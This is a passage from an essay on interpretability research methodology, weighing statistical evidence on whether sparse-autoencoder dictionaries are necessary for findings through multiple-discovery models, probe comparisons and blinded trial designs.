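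A simple chance model shows how a field can have many findings that were made independently more than once, even though most of its discoveries would have been missing without the person who made them. Suppose each possible finding attracts an average of μ independent discoveries, following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The ratio of findings made twice to findings made once is then μ/2. If 40 findings have one discoverer and 10 have two, μ is about 0.5. The probability that nobody else made a given discoverer's finding is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and about 80 further findings have no discoverer yet.

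Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, re-examined 264 multiples collected by Merton and 1,434 collected by Simonton, along with data on proteins and highly cited papers. The number of co-discoverers followed a long-tailed distribution instead of a Poisson one, so a few discoveries had a great many discoverers. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. But with a long tail, the average rate of duplication mostly reflects the popular problems, so it should be applied to any particular finding with caution.

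Their largest dataset also uses a loose test of sameness. It counts papers as versions of one breakthrough if each displaces the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the old one. Two papers can meet this test with different findings. For example, a dictionary study and a probing study might both displace the same earlier account of how models rhyme, but give conflicting explanations.

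Apparent multiples are also not always independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used citation patterns to search for simultaneous discoveries. Of 80 highly cited candidates examined by hand, 64 were judged to be simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of these were by separate groups that acknowledged each other. In the other 30, the same researchers had spread one discovery over several papers.

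Separate groups usually share some background. Merton observed that distant scientists respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Suppose ten groups without dictionaries each have a 1% chance of making a certain finding this year, so the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If a widely read paper then draws attention to the topic and raises each group's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 89%. If groups with and without a dictionary both make the finding after such a paper, whether this is evidence that the dictionary was unnecessary depends on where the paper's idea came from. If the idea came from a dictionary, both groups might have missed the finding without one.

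In the case of emergent misalignment, the shared background was a behaviour that researchers had discovered without a dictionary, so this objection is weak there. Multiple discoveries are most convincing when the discoverers share almost nothing. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) gives the example of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians in widely separated cultures found at about the same time and for the same purpose. Interpretability has no comparable case, because its researchers read the same forums and often study the same few open models.

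The lack of an independent discovery is only weak evidence that the dictionary was necessary. Once a dictionary finding is public, anyone who might have made it independently has probably read about it and moved on. Unpublished findings are more useful because others can still make them independently. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Henry Cavendish left many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and others made them again. A laboratory could create the same situation deliberately by withholding a dictionary finding for a blinded test.

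Merton's view of scientific genius also suggests a way to express necessity as a number of searchers. He thought that other scientists would eventually rediscover a genius's findings, but that it would take a group of them to do it. In the example where teams succeed 18 times out of 20 with a dictionary and 8 times without one, a team without a dictionary fails 60% of the time. The chance that at least one team succeeds would reach 90% with about 4.5 such teams working independently, since 0.6^4.5 is about 0.10. A dictionary would then be worth roughly 4.5 teams for that finding, and its owner could compare its cost with the cost of those teams.

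### A toolkit with and without dictionaries

Practitioners can use a dictionary alongside other methods, so Kantamneni and colleagues designed their comparison of probes to test whether adding dictionary probes to existing methods improves the results. They called this comparison the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow.

They chose the best method on validation data, first from a baseline quiver of ordinary probes and then from a larger one that included dictionary probes. The dictionary's contribution on each dataset is

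Δ = test AUC of the method chosen from the larger quiver − test AUC of the method chosen from the baseline quiver

Choosing the method on validation data is important because a practitioner doesn't know the test results. Under this rule, adding a method to the quiver can lower the test score, which could never happen if the method were chosen by its test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while a dictionary probe scores 0.91 on the validation data by luck and 0.88 on the test data. A practitioner with the larger quiver then picks the dictionary probe, and Δ is 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02.

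Something like this may explain why average performance fell slightly across the 113 datasets, where the procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14. When data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, it chose dictionary probes for up to 40, again with no meaningful gain. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that adding several dictionary probes at once may disadvantage dictionaries, since each added probe is another chance to pick one that merely fits the validation data. But the best dictionary probe also did worse than the best baseline in direct comparisons, so the selection rule can't be the whole explanation.

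When the team corrupted labels or changed the test data, the validation data no longer resembled the test data and couldn't guide the choice. So the team had to compare one dictionary probe with logistic regression directly.

The result also depended on which arrows the baseline quiver contained. The dictionary's win rate had risen from 2.2% to 19.6% (the second figure covers 60 datasets) when its probes could use the whole text and the baselines could not. The earlier Anthropic study had given its baseline the highest value of each position in the activations, but this works badly because a single position seldom represents anything by itself. So Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

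score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t, q is a learned direction that determines how much each token counts, and v is a learned direction for the concept. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When this method was added to the baselines, the dictionary's win rate fell to 8.7%.

More than half of the dictionary's wins therefore depended on the absence of one alternative. Subhash and Josh say that throughout their project, promising results for dictionaries disappeared in this way once they had worked hard on a baseline. Improving the baseline is fair in a test of detection, where everyone knows the concept from the start. In a test of discovery, it would be unfair to improve the baseline after seeing which findings it had missed, because researchers could then tailor it to those findings.

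### Counting findings instead of accuracy

The same design would suit discovery if the organisers counted findings instead of measuring AUC. Under the blinded protocol, they would randomly assign some teams a fixed toolkit of prompts, probes, data searches and average activation differences, and other teams the same toolkit plus a dictionary. All teams would have the same hours, so a team that reads latents would have less time for prompts, as it would in practice. Teams would choose which hypotheses to submit, instead of selecting on validation data, and the organisers would count the hypotheses confirmed on fresh texts, instead of measuring test AUC.

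Suppose one team with a dictionary and one without search each of 20 datasets, and the organisers pool the confirmed findings:

| Finding made by | Number (invented) |
|---|---|
| Both teams | 48 |
| Only the team with a dictionary | 20 |
| Only the team without one | 12 |

Teams with dictionaries made 68 findings and teams without them made 60, a difference of 0.4 findings per dataset. The teams with dictionaries made 20 findings that the others missed, and missed 12 that the others made. Those 20 findings did not necessarily require a dictionary, because two teams with identical tools would also differ. The organisers should therefore add a second team without a dictionary for each dataset. If the second teams also make 60 findings in total and share 46 of them with the first teams without dictionaries, they will have made 14 that those teams missed. About 14 of the 20 findings might then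 reflect the ordinary difference between two teams, leaving about 6 attributable to the dictionary.

If the organisers also record when each team submits each finding, one study can separate speed from necessity. These invented averages per dataset show what a purely faster tool would look like:

| Hours of searching | With a dictionary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
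| 24 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The dictionary more than doubles the number of findings after an hour but makes almost no difference after a day. If it had still made a large difference after a day, the case for calling it necessary would be much stronger. Even then, the study could not rule out that the difference would disappear after a month.

The choice of datasets could decide the result, because a probe-based search can miss a cue that isn't the strongest one. The dictionary would have little to add if every dataset had one obvious flaw, and an advantage if every dataset had heavily layered flaws, so the organisers should sample datasets that people actually use.

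### A single discovery in the past

None of these estimators can rerun a discovery that has already been published. DeepMind's team, for example, can't unlearn what it knows about the question marks. The best available substitute is a group of similar cases, but people can disagree about which cases are similar.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) defines the probability that a treatment caused the response of one person, Ann, which is essentially the same as PN. Tian and Pearl's limits on this probability require data on people comparable to Ann, including some who received the treatment at random and some who came to it the same way she did. For DeepMind's flaw, the equivalent would be a randomized trial on other flawed datasets, along with records of teams that chose for themselves whether to use a dictionary.

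Suppose such a trial used 12 datasets, each with a cue that separates the classes. If the dictionary teams caught the cue in all 12 and the teams without dictionaries missed it in 7, PN would be 7/12, or 0.58. But the cue in DeepMind's data was conspicuous, because only the harmless requests contained questions. If four of the 12 datasets had an equally conspicuous cue and the teams without dictionaries missed it in only one of them, PN for those four would be 0.25. Both figures are reasonable estimates for the question marks. DeepMind's team was also building a probe, not auditing its data, which might have made it more likely to miss the cue and so raise the estimate.

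It may also be unclear whether the idea came from the dictionary. A researcher who reads a latent's top texts might have noticed the pattern in them without the latent. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* deals with uncertain exposure by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure happened. If PN is 0.58 and there is an 80% chance that the latent supplied the idea, the result is about 0.46.

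Records from before the discovery can narrow the estimate further. About a year before Anthropic's dictionary study, an essay had named rhymed poetry as a test of whether models think ahead. The dictionary therefore wasn't necessary to raise that hypothesis, although the essay's author couldn't confirm it. For CoLA, the answer depends on how one words the finding. The dataset's validation study had already shown that some labels were doubtful. Only the claim that about a quarter are wrong was new, and that figure came from a vote that the latent merely prompted.

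If a dated record shows that someone independently made the same discovery without a dictionary, then people did not need one within that period. No record of a single discovery can prove that a dictionary was necessary, because someone might have made the discovery without one a month later. A careful claim of necessity would name the alternatives and the period, for example "teams with prompts and probes missed 7 of 12 comparable flaws in a week", and let readers judge how comparable the cases are.
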